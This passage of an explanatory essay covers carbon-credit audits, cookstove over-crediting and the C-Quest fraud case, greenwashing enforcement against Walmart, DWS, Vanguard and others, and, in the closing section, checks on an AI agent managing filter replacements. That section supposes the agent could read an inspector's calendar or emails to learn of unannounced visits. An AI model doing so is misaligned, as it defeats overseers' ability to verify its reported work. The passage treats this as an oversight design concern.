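Verra argues in its defence that the party seeking approval pays for the audit in almost every industry, and asks who else would. It also points out that its staff review every audit, that it introduced a scorecard for auditors in 2024, and that it suspended four auditors over 37 rice-growing projects. The suspensions show that Verra sometimes acts against auditors, though they came after the auditors had approved the projects.

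Gujarat's present system is one answer to Verra's question, since factories there pay a fixed price to an auditor they do not choose. Verra objects that carbon projects vary too much for standard prices, and auditing a remote forest is indeed harder to price than sampling a chimney. But a standard-setter could assign the auditor and either negotiate the fee itself or set fees by project size and type. Verra still defends letting developers choose their auditors, and no study has tested random assignment in a carbon market.

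Assigned auditors would probably make fewer generous judgements, but they could not correct a bad baseline rule. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again, but it cannot measure the forest that would have existed without the project. The nearest substitute for a back-check is the kind of comparison that West and his critics argued about, which works better for a large group of projects than for one.

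Central baselines deal with the problem more directly. Under Verra's new forest method, VM0048, and a similar standard, ART TREES, developers no longer choose a reference area. Instead, data providers with no stake in the number of credits calculate the average yearly deforestation across a whole state or country over five or six years, and the forecast is based on that average. Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement because it removes one of the main sources of inflation.

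The baseline is still a forecast. In places without such a scheme, actual deforestation has differed from the forecast by as much as 100%. These errors would roughly cancel out if places joined at random, but a government that expects deforestation to fall anyway has the most to gain from joining. VM0048 also lets individual projects use a model to decide their share of a region's expected forest loss, and such modelling was a large part of the earlier problem.

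Swinfield and colleagues therefore recommend issuing credits only after comparing each project with matched land over the same period. Some newer crediting methods for tree planting and forest management already do this. Developers would not wait longer for their credits, because they already have to wait for measurements of the protected forest. But they could not know in advance how many credits a given result would earn, which makes a project harder to finance. West, Wunder and colleagues point out that someone might also deliberately damage the comparison land to make a project look better.

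Nobody can yet say how well the new forest rules work. In July 2025, Verra wrote that no project had completed registration under VM0048. In April 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests despite being oversold* said the older methods had largely been phased out and the new ones faced major delays. By then the market had shrunk to about a quarter of its 2022 peak of $2 billion.

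Integrity labels are meant to help buyers tell good credits from bad ones. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which assesses crediting methods, has approved VM0048. Some of the council's technical experts resigned after disputed decisions to endorse forest methods, according to West and colleagues (2025). An approved method can rule out the worst baselines, but the council approved VM0048 before any project had produced results under it, so a buyer cannot treat the label as evidence that a particular forest would otherwise have disappeared.

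Some researchers would phase out most credits except those for permanently removing carbon dioxide from the air. *Most carbon offsets are junk* (Goreau, 2025) relays a news summary of their review of 25 years of evidence, whose co-author Stephen Lezak said that "almost everything up until this point has failed". Hardly anyone would capture the gas with machines and store it underground without being paid, so a company that does this has a much simpler baseline, and its claim depends mostly on quantities that an inspector can measure.

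Buyers pay much more for that certainty. Climeworks, one such company, charges about $500 a tonne, while forest credits sell for $5 to $15, according to *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world*, a blog post by one of Swinfield's co-authors. If developers issued a tenth as many forest credits and charged ten times as much for each, a tonne would cost $50 to $150. That is still far less than machine removal, but the buyer would still rely on an estimate of what would have happened to the trees without the project.

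## Cookstove carbon credits: audits of data supplied by the seller

Cookstove projects earn carbon credits by giving households stoves that use less fuel than an open fire or an old charcoal burner. An inspector could easily visit a kitchen and check whether the stove still works, which is not possible for the forest that would have existed without a conservation project. But the projects' figures usually come from surveys run by the developer, and one of the largest developers has admitted to falsifying its data.

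More than 2.1 billion people burn wood, charcoal or similar fuels in their stoves every day, according to the economists Berkouwer and Dean. *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024) reports that cookstove projects had earned about 79 million credits by May 2023.

### From a stove to a credit

In simplified form, a project's credits for a year are

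stoves handed out × share still in use × wood saved per stove × share of wood not regrown × CO2 per tonne of wood

The fourth term accounts for regrowth, because growing trees take up carbon dioxide. If new trees replace the ones people burn, saving wood makes little lasting difference to the carbon dioxide in the air, so a project should earn credit only for wood that people cut faster than it grows back. The full formulas also cover other gases, and many deduct 5% for emissions that the project causes elsewhere.

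The wood saved is the amount a household burned before the project minus the amount it burns now, so small percentage errors in those two figures can produce a large percentage error in the saving. Suppose a family burned 3 tonnes a year before the project and burns 2 tonnes now, a saving of 1 tonne. If the developer's first figure is 10% too high and the second is 10% too low, the calculated saving is 3.3 − 1.8 = 1.5 tonnes, which is 50% too high.

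The next table puts that error into a project with 10,000 stoves and adds two others of the same size.

| | Actual | Claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Stoves handed out | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share still in use | 60% | 90% |
| Wood saved per stove in use | 1 tonne | 1.5 tonnes |
| Share of wood not regrown | 50% | 75% |
| CO2 per tonne of wood | 1.6 tonnes | 1.6 tonnes |
| Credits per year | 4,800 | 16,200 |

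Each of the three wrong figures is 50% too high, and together they give the developer 3.4 times the credits it should have. Real formulas have more terms, and two more errors of this size would raise the factor to 7.6.

### Fifty-one projects against the published evidence

Gill-Wiehl and colleagues recalculated the credits of 51 projects in 25 countries. These projects accounted for 40% of all credits issued under the five sets of rules they studied. The researchers mostly chose the largest projects in the countries with the most credits, and added ten small and medium-sized ones at random. They kept only projects where they could reproduce the developer's result exactly, which left out the least transparent developers.

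They then replaced the developers' figures with values from published research, first one term at a time and then all together. Where the research gave a range, they drew values from it at random 10,000 times. The last column of the table shows the factor by which each term alone inflated the whole sample's credits.

| Term | Developers' figures | Published evidence | Effect alone |
|---|---|---|---|
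| Stoves still in use | 86% | 58% | 1.4 |
| Meals cooked on the new stove | 98% | 52% | 1.4 |
| Meals for which the household also uses its old stove | 2% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Share of wood not regrown | On average 3 times the published value | Varies by place | 1.7 |
| Wood needed to make a tonne of charcoal | 4.8 tonnes or more | Direct estimates of emissions from charcoal | 1.5 |
| Household fuel use | Sometimes implausibly high or low | 2–4 megajoules of heat per person per day | 1.4 |
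| Extra cooking once a household has a better stove | Often ignored | 22% | 1.0 |
| Emissions per tonne of fuel | Often those of a fossil fuel | Estimates for each cooking fuel | 0.6 |

After all the corrections, the projects had saved about 2.9 million tonnes but had been issued 26.7 million credits. That is 9.2 times as many credits as their savings justified, with a margin of error from 7.0 to 11.5. Multiplying the effects of the individual corrections gives only about 4.6. The two figures need not match, because the formula subtracts one amount of fuel from another, so the effect of each correction depends on the others.

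Taken alone, the emissions figure disadvantaged the developers by giving the sample 40% too few credits. Rules that began under the United Nations scheme assume that households would otherwise have burned a fossil fuel. This assumption was a workaround for an early agreement not to credit reduced deforestation.

The figures for stove use came from weak surveys. In the standard survey under one common set of rules, an interviewer asks whether the household used the new stove in the past week or month. A yes counts as full use for the whole crediting period of one or two years, with a deduction if the household also reports using its old stove. The interviewer works for the project that supplied the stove, and people tend to give the answer they think the interviewer wants. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues cite research in which this tendency doubled reported use. For comparison, they relied on studies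 with more frequent surveys, interviewers independent of the project, and photos, field tests or sensors to back up the answers.

Those studies covered similar projects, though, not the households in the sample. The share of meals cooked on the new stove also ranged from 16% to 85% across the studies, so a well-run project could have done much better than the middle value. This makes the comparison better evidence about the market than about any one project. The 9.2 could also be too low, because the researchers made little or no correction for projects that would have gone ahead without credits.

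The rules allowed many of the inflated figures. Better estimates of the share of wood not regrown had been public for eight years, but every project in the sample used a higher figure. Some developers kept records of fuel purchases but did not use them to calculate their credits.

### Metered stoves

Three projects with stoves that burn wood pellets had the most accurate results, but they still received 1.5 times as many credits as they should have. Under their rules, the developer tracks every household's fuel use through meters or sales records, then calculates how much fuel the old stove would have needed to deliver the same energy. If a family goes back to its open fire, it burns fewer pellets and the developer earns fewer credits, without anyone having to ask the family. For firewood stoves under the rules with the one-question survey, the figure was 23.5 times, though with a very wide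 margin of error.

Much of the remaining excess came from the term for how fast the forest grows back, which a meter in a kitchen cannot measure. The rest came from extra cooking. The calculation counts all the heat from the new stove as replacing heat from the old one, but families with an additional burner often cook more.

The 1.5 figure indicates only how accurate the rules could be with honest records. None of the three projects had issued credits at the time of sampling, so Gill-Wiehl and colleagues used the developers' forecasts of how many households would use the stoves. They also left the usage figures uncorrected, reasoning that the rules require direct measurement. A developer could still falsify its pellet sales, but a verifier could compare the reported sales with the pellet mill's deliveries.

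Gill-Wiehl and colleagues want the carbon market to pay only for stoves that meet the World Health Organization's definition of clean, such as gas, electric and ethanol stoves and a few pellet stoves. People who work on simpler stoves objected. In *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting in the cookstoves sector*, Roth, Masera and colleagues welcomed the scrutiny of credits but wanted better cooking to reach everyone. A family that gathers firewood for free may be unable to afford gas or pellets.

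According to the study, clean stoves are often the hardest for a family to keep using because the fuel costs money, so carbon finance could make the most difference there. Developers of simple stoves could also use cautious published values, which are free, to stop over-crediting without buying meters. But they would earn far fewer credits, and some projects for poor households might close unless buyers paid more for each credit. The researchers hope buyers would pay more for credits they could trust.

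### What C-Quest Capital admitted

Loose rules can produce too many credits even when a developer reports its survey results honestly. C-Quest Capital, a large developer based in Washington, reported its results dishonestly. On October 2, 2024, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US market regulator, announced its first fraud cases over voluntary carbon credits, against the company and two former executives.

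C-Quest settled with the CFTC and admitted that it had given false data to a standard-setter and to auditors between 2019 and at least December 2023 (*In the Matter of CQC Impact Investors LLC*, 2024, which uses the company's legal name). The data exaggerated how much people used its stoves and LED light bulbs and how much energy these saved. Staff called the falsification "managing" the data, and some of the compliance staff took part. C-Quest received millions more credits than it should have. It paid a $1 million penalty, which the CFTC had reduced because the company cooperated.

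Jason Steele, the former chief operating officer, admitted in the CFTC's *In the Matter of Jason Steele* (2024) that he had intentionally taken part. He also pleaded guilty to three criminal conspiracy charges.

### What prosecutors allege

Most of the detail comes from accusations against Kenneth Newcombe, the founder and former chief executive, and Tridip Goswami, who led the team that calculated the credits. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York set out the main allegations in *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*.

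Prosecutors say that in August 2021, surveys for two projects in Malawi and two in Zambia showed only about half the savings C-Quest had expected. Newcombe wrote that this was "a disaster for us". Goswami eventually told the others that the only option was "to 'revise' the survey results". According to prosecutors, Newcombe, Goswami and Steele agreed to change the data and had someone from outside the company fill in false survey forms to match.

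They also allege that employees repaired or rebuilt broken and missing stoves in the survey samples, then reported them as working. Each repair could add many stoves to the claim because C-Quest surveyed a small number of households and extrapolated. If a sample of 100 households represents 100,000, each repair adds 1,000 working stoves.

The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024), a civil case against Newcombe, adds that staff dropped unfavourable survey results and had a local agent falsify others. It also alleges that in 2022 Newcombe gave an employee a target number of credits per household, and that staff altered a project's data to reach it. Newcombe later signed a statement that the project's information was accurate.

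Newcombe denied the charges, according to the law firm Bracewell (2024). In December 2024, the judge postponed both men's criminal trial because Newcombe was being treated for cancer (Carbon Pulse, *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial*, 2024). In the latest reported step, in August 2025, the judge declined a government request to speed up the case (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case*, 2025). No verdict has been reported as of 2026, so the charges against both men remain allegations.

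### How the figures got through

Verra set the standard, and had also registered many of the forest projects. C-Quest surveyed the households, wrote the monitoring reports and gave them to the auditors and to Verra, with a signed assurance that they were accurate. The auditors then sent Verra their own reports, but the household data in those also came from C-Quest.

C-Quest also had influence over the rules. It admitted helping to create the method for calculating its credits, and Verra acknowledged in its *C-Quest Capital Statement* that Newcombe sat on its board until the end of 2023. The indictment, as quoted in Down To Earth's *Discredited again*, alleges that Newcombe supported a new method in 2020 because he believed it would bring C-Quest more credits. Prosecutors say that C-Quest's executives tricked Verra, and do not accuse it of knowing about the false data.

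People inside the company exposed the scheme. By C-Quest Capital's account, a committee of non-executive directors hired a law firm in early 2024 to review the business. The company replaced Newcombe and reported the findings to Verra and the US authorities. C-Quest has an interest in giving this account, but prosecutors confirm that the Justice Department had not known of the misconduct before the company disclosed it, which was one of their reasons for not charging the company. The new managers also removed from C-Quest's count nearly 175,000 stoves that they believed were broken or no longer in use.

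Verra suspended the projects in June 2024 and reviewed them. The 22 projects in its first results had received 15.8 million credits. Verra judged 5,004,915 of these, just under a third, to be excess and cancelled that number at C-Quest's request. Two projects in Malawi accounted for two-thirds of the excess. Verra then lifted the suspension of all 22, while four projects in Mexico and Guatemala remained under review. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *CFTC, DOJ and SEC Announce First Coordinated Action*, gives the scheme's size as about 6 million credits.

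The cancelled credits came from C-Quest's unsold stock. In June 2024 the company said all the credits its customers had bought were valid, but in October it admitted selling some that it had obtained by deception. Cancelling an equal number of unsold credits corrects the total, but it does not correct the survey data behind the credits already sold.

By Verra's corrected count, C-Quest had received about 1.5 credits for each one that was justified. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues found a much higher ratio, 9.2, in a different set of projects. Verra was presumably calculating how many credits its rules would have allowed if the data had not been falsified, while Gill-Wiehl and colleagues also questioned the rules. Generous rules may therefore have created more worthless cookstove credits than falsified surveys did.

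### Checking forms and checking kitchens

Suppose a developer hands an auditor 400 completed survey forms. The auditor draws 40 at random, compares them with the developer's spreadsheet and recalculates the total. This would catch typing errors and a misused formula. But if someone invented the forms to match the spreadsheet, the auditor would find nothing wrong, even after checking all 400. Sampling the developer's records rather than the stoves can show whether the data are consistent, but not whether they are true. According to prosecutors, the outsider who filled in forms for Malawi and Zambia made the data consistent in this way.

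Visiting the surveyed households would be better, but it would not expose the other alleged trick, because the repaired stoves would be working. The auditor should instead draw addresses from the full list of installations, including homes the developer never surveyed, and arrive without notice, as the colleges did in Gujarat. This would also expose stoves that the developer listed but never installed.

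An auditor would not need many visits to catch a large exaggeration. If a developer claims that 90% of its stoves work and the truth is 60%, an auditor who checks 20 stoves at random should find about 12 working instead of 18. The chance of finding 18 or more would be less than 0.5%. Conditions differ between villages, so a real check would need more visits over a wider area, and travel would be the main cost.

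A short visit can show that a stove exists and works, but not how many meals the family cooked on it last year. Asking the family has the same weakness as the developer's surveys. Some projects use a kitchen performance test, in which staff weigh a household's fuel over several days. This is more reliable than asking, but the family knows that someone is watching and may use the new stove more than usual. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that real use of the new stove could be up to 53% lower than in the test, and use of the old one up to 29% higher. They drew on a 2017 study by Simons and colleagues, who had measured the effect with unobtrusive sensors.

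An unannounced visit prevents the developer from preparing the kitchen, but the family may still behave differently while the visitor is there. A temperature sensor left on each stove for several months can record when the stove is used after the visit. The readings are independent only if someone other than the developer chooses the households and collects the data.

C-Quest's new managers promised more rigorous use of heat sensors, more kitchen tests and a stricter standard for sample sizes. Larger samples reduce errors due to chance, but they don't correct the bias introduced when a survey team repairs stoves before counting them.

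## Enforcement against false sustainability claims

To convict C-Quest's founder of fraud, prosecutors have to prove that he knew the survey figures were false. Regulators who police green advertising often need to show only that a company lacked good evidence for its claims to customers, or that its own documents contradicted them. They can therefore act against a claim about a distant factory or forest without going there.

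### The duty to hold evidence

Suppose a shop advertises a towel as made with half the usual amount of water. To prove this false, a regulator would have to find the mill, get inside and measure its water use, perhaps in another country and years after the mill made the towel. But if the law requires the shop to have evidence before it advertises, the regulator can ask to see the measurements. If the shop has none, it has broken the law, even if the mill did save the water.

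The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, applied this rule in a civil case against Walmart. The FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Relief* (2022) treats a claim as deceptive if it was false, misleading or "not substantiated at the time" the company made it. Under this standard, a company must have proof before it advertises, rather than look for it after someone complains.

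The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US investment firms, can penalise a firm for lacking procedures to keep its public statements accurate. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) must show that a statement was false or misleading, but it does not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead, and it can order a company to hand over documents.

### Rayon sold as bamboo

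Manufacturers make rayon by dissolving plant cellulose in chemicals such as sodium hydroxide and forcing the solution into an acid bath, where it hardens into fibres. Under US law, the fibre is rayon whether the cellulose comes from wood, cotton or bamboo. A seller may call a fabric bamboo only if its fibres come directly from the plant.

In January 2010 the FTC (2010) sent letters explaining this to 78 retailers, including Kohl's and Walmart. It announced settlements with four other large sellers in 2013 and with four more in 2015, when it also sent Walmart a reminder. Yet according to the FTC, Kohl's and Walmart had each marketed at least two dozen rayon products as bamboo since at least January 2015. Walmart's website listed a towel set as "100% Bamboo" and described some bamboo sheets as environmentally friendly.

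In April 2022, Kohl's agreed to pay $2.5 million and Walmart $3 million. The settlements barred both companies from making sustainability claims without evidence and required them to keep records and certify compliance, according to the Department of Justice's *Kohl’s and Walmart Agree to Pay $5.5 Million in Combined Penalties*.

The FTC used its power to seek civil penalties when it has already ruled a practice deceptive and the company knew the practice was unlawful. Each of the 2010 letters came with a summary of earlier rulings, so the FTC could later cite the letters as proof of what the two retailers knew.

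The complaint against Walmart cites product listings, the legal definition of rayon, an account of how factories make it, and the earlier warnings, but no laboratory test of a towel. To rebut the environmental claims, the FTC cited federal regulations that list the hazardous pollutants this kind of manufacturing emits, rather than measuring emissions at the mills that supplied Walmart. If one of those mills had captured all its fumes, Walmart would have had to produce the evidence.

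Most of the complaint's examples were goods that Walmart had bought from other companies. The FTC held Walmart responsible anyway, because the textile rules cover sellers as well as manufacturers. A retailer that relies on a supplier's claim therefore risks liability if the claim is false.

The settlements came twelve years after the first letter, even though the listings were public on Walmart's website. According to the FTC, Walmart stopped some of the practices only after the agency asked it for information. Penalties against eight competitors had not led it to check its own stock.

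### An insider at DWS

DWS, a fund manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, made a claim that was much harder to check from outside. In its annual report for 2020, it told investors that €459 billion, more than half the money it managed, had been through "ESG integration". This meant that DWS graded companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria so its fund managers could consider the risks before investing. But an internal assessment a month earlier had found that "only a small fraction of the investment platform" did this, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business, *Fired executive says Deutsche Bank’s DWS overstated sustainable-investing efforts*.

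A list of a fund's shares does not show whether the manager looked at a grade before buying them. Desiree Fixler, who became DWS's sustainability chief in 2020, could see the process from inside. She wanted to know how Wirecard, a German payments company, had got into a fund that was supposed to consider governance. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that more than $2 billion of its cash did not exist. DWS's system had given Wirecard its second-highest grade for business ethics and did not lower it until July. Fixler also told the board that the system failed to identify companies with income from coal and fracking.

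Fixler says that she objected to the annual report before publication and that DWS ignored her corrections. DWS fired her on March 11, 2021, the day before the report came out, and said her office had not made enough progress. DWS defended its figures by pointing out that the accounting firm KPMG had audited the report and that an outside firm had found no substance in her complaint. DWS presumably chose and paid both firms, much as the Gujarat plants chose and paid their auditors.

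The newspaper published Fixler's account on August 1, 2021, and SEC staff opened an investigation the same day. According to the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023), DWS's American subsidiary failed to follow parts of its own ESG policy from August 2018 until late 2021. The subsidiary agreed to pay $19 million over the ESG statements, without admitting or denying the findings. The other $6 million of the $25 million total settled a separate anti-money-laundering case.

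In 2019 a senior DWS executive wrote that every investment team used the company's "ESG Engine" to make decisions. According to The D&O Diary's *Deutsche Bank Unit Hit with SEC Penalties Over ESG Claims* (2023), DWS had no procedures to confirm whether staff consulted the engine, recorded ESG factors in their research or included them in recommendations. DWS therefore had no means of knowing whether the executive's statement was true, and the SEC could penalize it without deciding whether any investment was good for the environment.

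German prosecutors reached a similar conclusion after searching DWS's offices in 2022 and 2024. In 2022 they said the evidence indicated that ESG factors played a part in only a minority of investments, according to the trade publication IPE. In April 2025 DWS accepted a €25 million fine, according to Insurance Journal's *Deutsche Bank’s DWS Pays $27 Million in German Greenwashing Case* (2025). DWS conceded that its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant".

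DWS reported €115 billion of ESG assets in its next annual report, 75% below the earlier figure, according to ETF Stream's *Fixler ‘won the battle’ on ESG against DWS, Robert Eccles says*. A stricter definition may explain some of the fall, since DWS also stopped using the "ESG integrated" label. But if the figure depends so heavily on how the company defines ESG, investors could not have learned much from the original €459 billion.

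### The whistleblower's reward

US law offers people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30% of the money that the SEC collects as a result. In this case, that would be between $1.9 million and $5.7 million. On April 9, 2026, the SEC refused to pay Fixler anything (order attached to Kohn and Yoder's *Petition for Review*, 2026).

The SEC refused because it found that Fixler had not given the information "voluntarily", which under its rules means before officials ask for it. SEC staff contacted her two days after the article appeared, and she filed a formal report the following day. The SEC did not dispute that she had given it information it lacked. It argued that the programme exists to make people come forward early, and that Fixler had known about the misstatements since at least March 2021 but had gone to a newspaper instead.

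Fixler appealed in May 2026. Her lawyer says insiders go to the press to warn the public and put pressure on the wrongdoer because SEC investigations can stay confidential for years (Wanamaker, 2026, *Media-First Deutsche Bank Whistleblower Denied SEC Award*). Wanamaker, who works for the law firm that represents Fixler, also reports that Fixler spent more than 100 hours over two years helping the investigators.

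The SEC's rule may persuade some insiders to report sooner. But this investigation began because of the newspaper article, and employees of other fund managers who are thinking of speaking out can see that Fixler lost her job and has so far received no award. Insiders can reveal false claims that leave no outward sign, but an overseer that depends on them has to give them good reason to speak.

### Funds that held what they said they excluded

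A fund's promise not to invest in coal or gambling is easier to check than DWS's claims, because a verifier can compare the fund's holdings with its list of exclusions. ASIC brought three cases over such promises in 2023.

The largest penalty was for Vanguard's "Ethically Conscious" bond fund, which opened in August 2018. The data company Bloomberg designed an index for the fund to follow, and the research firm MSCI did the screening. *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)* (O'Bryan, 2024) records that about 74% of the fund by value had not undergone any ESG screening as of February 2021. The fund also held at least 23 securities from 12 issuers that broke its criteria, which covered areas such as fossil fuels and alcohol.

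The 74% makes some of Vanguard's statements look worse than they were. Much of the fund was government bonds, and Vanguard's formal investor documents and website promised only to screen companies. The judge, O'Bryan, accepted that reading. Only 6.4% of the fund's corporate category, by value, had not been screened. But a press release and two online videos gave the impression that Vanguard screened everything, which was far from the truth.

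Even the narrower promise was false, because the screening of companies had three gaps:

- MSCI generally researched only companies listed on a stock exchange.
- When several companies shared a stock market code, MSCI researched the one with the most debt and applied the result to the rest.
- From July 2020, the fossil fuel screen left out companies that earned money from transporting thermal coal or exploring for it.

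In August 2019 a potential investor asked Vanguard why the fund held securities that appeared connected to fossil fuels. Bloomberg explained that MSCI had not rated those issuers, and that the index allowed unrated issuers. A missing rating therefore had the same effect as a pass. Admitting only rated issuers would have closed this gap, though it would also have excluded some harmless companies.

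Vanguard's staff knew about the limits of the screening from the start. MSCI told a manager in July 2018 that it did not screen government bonds. That October, the manager asked Bloomberg to correct a fact sheet that wrongly said they were screened. Two months later, the manager appeared in the two videos, which contained the same error. A Vanguard director later gave evidence that the team that understood the index was separate from the team that maintained the investor documents, and that they had no formal procedure for passing on such problems.

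Both sides agreed that Vanguard had not meant to break the law, but O'Bryan found that it had made the press release and videos with reckless disregard for their accuracy. The court set the penalty at A$12.9 million, which ASIC (2024) called the highest yet for greenwashing, the practice of making false or exaggerated environmental claims. ASIC built its case on Vanguard's own documents, which the company had to hand over.

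Mercer, a pension provider, said that seven "Sustainable Plus" options excluded companies involved in alcohol, gambling or carbon-intensive fossil fuels. The options did hold such companies, and Mercer admitted misleading the public (Horan, 2024, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Mercer Superannuation (Australia) Limited*). The statements dated from November 2021, and ASIC sued about 15 months later. The penalty was A$11.3 million, according to *Mercer receives greenwashing penalty from Federal Court* (rnath, 2024).

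In the third case, ASIC accused the pension fund Active Super of investing in gambling, tobacco, Russia, oil tar sands and coal mining despite a policy against all of them. The law firm Ashurst notes that Active Super held some of these investments directly and others through outside funds. For the indirect investments, Active Super's own list of holdings might show only a stake in an outside fund, so a verifier would also need that fund's list.

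### The land behind a carbon-neutral watch

A "carbon neutral" claim is harder to check than a list of exclusions because it depends on carbon credits from projects elsewhere, such as forests or cookstoves. The environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe took Apple to court over one such claim, and in August 2025 a regional court in Frankfurt barred the company from advertising a watch in Germany as carbon neutral. Apple had offset part of the watch's emissions with eucalyptus plantations in Paraguay, but the leases on most of the land were due to end in 2029, and Apple could not guarantee their renewal. The court thought buyers would expect the trees to store the carbon for much longer.

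The court imposed no fine and ruled about two years after the watch went on sale. It could decide the case from the leases alone, without sending anyone to count trees or estimate a baseline. A plantation with secure leases and an inflated baseline would have been much harder to challenge this way.

### What the cases left unmeasured

Most of the claims that failed in these cases were about facts that documents can prove or disprove, rather than environmental outcomes. DWS described a step in its investment process, the Australian funds described what they owned, and the word "bamboo" described a material. The claim that rayon towels were good for the environment came closer to an outcome claim, and the FTC answered it with general facts about rayon factories.

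The distinction matters because many customers want the outcome. Someone who buys a fund without coal companies may hope to reduce coal mining. ASIC could establish that the fund held bonds it should have excluded, but its case did not address whether excluding them would have reduced coal mining. A fund could follow its exclusions perfectly and have no effect on emissions.

Legal cases also cannot show how common false claims are, because regulators choose which companies to pursue. Screenings of a wider range of claims measure this better. In 2020 the European Commission published a screening that rated just over half of the environmental claims it examined as vague, misleading or unfounded, and 40% as unsubstantiated. Those categories include claims that are true but unproven, so the share that is false could be much lower. The screening is also too old to describe today's advertising.

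### Early objections and late penalties

In each of the three cases below, someone had identified the problem long before the penalty.

| Company | False claims began | Early warning | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | By January 2015 | January 2010, from the FTC | April 2022 |
| DWS | August 2018 | November 2020, from Fixler to the board | September 2023 in the US, April 2025 in Germany |
| Vanguard | August 2018 | August 2018, from a certification body | September 2024 |

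Finding the problem was therefore only part of the difficulty. DWS and Vanguard received the warnings themselves and had a reason to keep advertising, but the warnings did not go to an overseer who could stop them. In Walmart's case, the overseer gave the warning but took twelve years to act on it.

The certification body, the Responsible Investment Association Australasia, came closest to preventing Vanguard's false claims. Vanguard applied to it for a label just before the fund opened. The association assessed whether the fund's documents accurately described its strategy and concluded that they did not, because the screening covered only a small part of the fund. Vanguard's own staff noted a recommendation to amend the documents, but Vanguard still issued the press release nine days after the association sent its assessment. The label was optional, so the association could withhold it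 but could not stop Vanguard from advertising the fund.

### Approval before the claim or punishment afterwards

If Vanguard had needed approval before calling the fund ethically conscious, the assessment might have prevented two and a half years of false statements to investors. This is the main argument for advance approval, and it is strongest where buyers cannot check a claim themselves or undo a purchase.

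The same episode shows a weakness of advance approval. The association put the screened share of the fund at 15 to 16%. A Vanguard analyst replied that it was 48%, but the figures both sides later agreed in court imply about 26%. An approver who depends on the applicant for data can approve a wrong figure, as auditors did with C-Quest's surveys. Approval also takes honest companies time and money, and it can go out of date. The gap in Vanguard's fossil fuel screen for thermal coal began in July 2020, almost two years after the fund opened.

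Punishing false claims afterwards lets most companies advertise without delay, and the regulator can concentrate on suspicious cases. It deters false claims only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Vanguard's fund brought in about A$1.03 million in revenue from 2018 to 2020. On that figure alone, a penalty of A$12.9 million would make the false claims unprofitable if the chance of getting caught exceeded about 8%. But the fund also improved Vanguard's reputation, a benefit that ASIC did not try to value in dollars, and a manager may give little weight to a penalty that arrives six years later.

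The European Union has considered both approaches. The Green Claims Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2023, would have required an independent verifier to approve environmental claims before companies could use them, but negotiations stalled in June 2025. The directive on empowering consumers for the green transition, which has applied since September 2026, bans some claims outright. Companies may no longer use general terms such as "eco-friendly" without recognised proof of excellent environmental performance, or say that offsets make a product climate-neutral. Officials can enforce the second ban by establishing that a claim relies on offsets, without judging the quality of those offsets.

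Such a ban is easy to enforce, but it also stops a company with excellent offsets from saying that they make its product neutral. The EU's markets authority has set criteria that investment funds must meet to use "ESG" or "sustainable" in their names, according to Courthouse News' *Deutsche Bank asset manager DWS fined $27 million for 'greenwashing'* (2025).

Britain relies mainly on punishment but has made it quicker. Since April 2025, its consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, has been able to fine companies for misleading claims without going to court.

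### Do strict rules make companies say less?

A company that says nothing about the environment cannot break a rule on environmental claims. The D&O Diary observes that the companies facing SEC cases over ESG claims were those that presented themselves as leaders, not those that ignored the subject. If regulators penalise only companies that make an effort and then overstate the results, others may keep quiet or stop making the effort. Canada's government made a similar argument in its 2025 budget, when it proposed removing parts of the greenwashing rules it had adopted a year earlier.

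DWS said less after the scandal, but this only weakly supports the objection, because the company's own staff had contradicted the €459 billion figure that it stopped giving investors. Greenpeace has accused DWS of also cutting back its sustainable investment work. That would be more worrying if true, because enforcement would have reduced the activity as well as the exaggeration. However, Greenpeace campaigns against investment in fossil fuels, and its accusation does not establish that the investigations caused any cut.

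Silence does more harm when a company drops a true claim because proving it costs too much. A small weaver with a cleaner process may be unable to afford measurements that a large competitor can. A regulator could reduce this cost by accepting cheaper evidence for modest claims, such as a supplier's records for a statement about the fibre, and requiring measurements only for larger ones.

Companies can also avoid much of the risk by describing their work more precisely. The Frankfurt prosecutors acknowledged that DWS was in the middle of a transformation but objected that it had advertised the result before finishing the work. DWS could have told investors that it was building a system to grade companies and that some of its teams had begun to use it. It would still have needed records of which teams those were.

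## Designing checks on AI agents' physical work

The city with 400 air filters can take most of its checking procedure from these older cases, but it has to decide much of that procedure before the agent orders any filters.

### A procedure for 400 filters

The city first writes down the claim it wants the agent to be able to make. "The filters were replaced" would be true even if the new filters were cheap or air leaked around their frames. A checkable version is that on June 30, each of the 400 units on an attached list contains a MERV 13 filter, fitted within the past 60 days, with no gaps around the frame. The Berkeley chemists and their critics argued for two years, partly about what "novel" and "success" meant, and defining the terms in advance avoids such a dispute. The city also marks the units that an existing maintenance contract covers, so that the agent cannot take credit for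 their filters.

To get evidence of the work, the city next gives the contractors a numbered label for each new filter and requires a photograph of each labelled filter in its unit. Contractors keep the old filters for a month, bagged and marked with the unit's number. The agent's report has one row per unit, which can be marked "done", "not done" or "could not confirm".

When the report arrives, a city employee draws units at random from the full list, and an inspector visits them without notice. Keeping these visits secret takes more care with an AI agent than with a contractor, because an agent that manages work orders may also be able to read the calendar the inspector uses to book a mechanical room, or the email asking a caretaker for the key. The inspector should arrange visits through a system that the agent cannot read.

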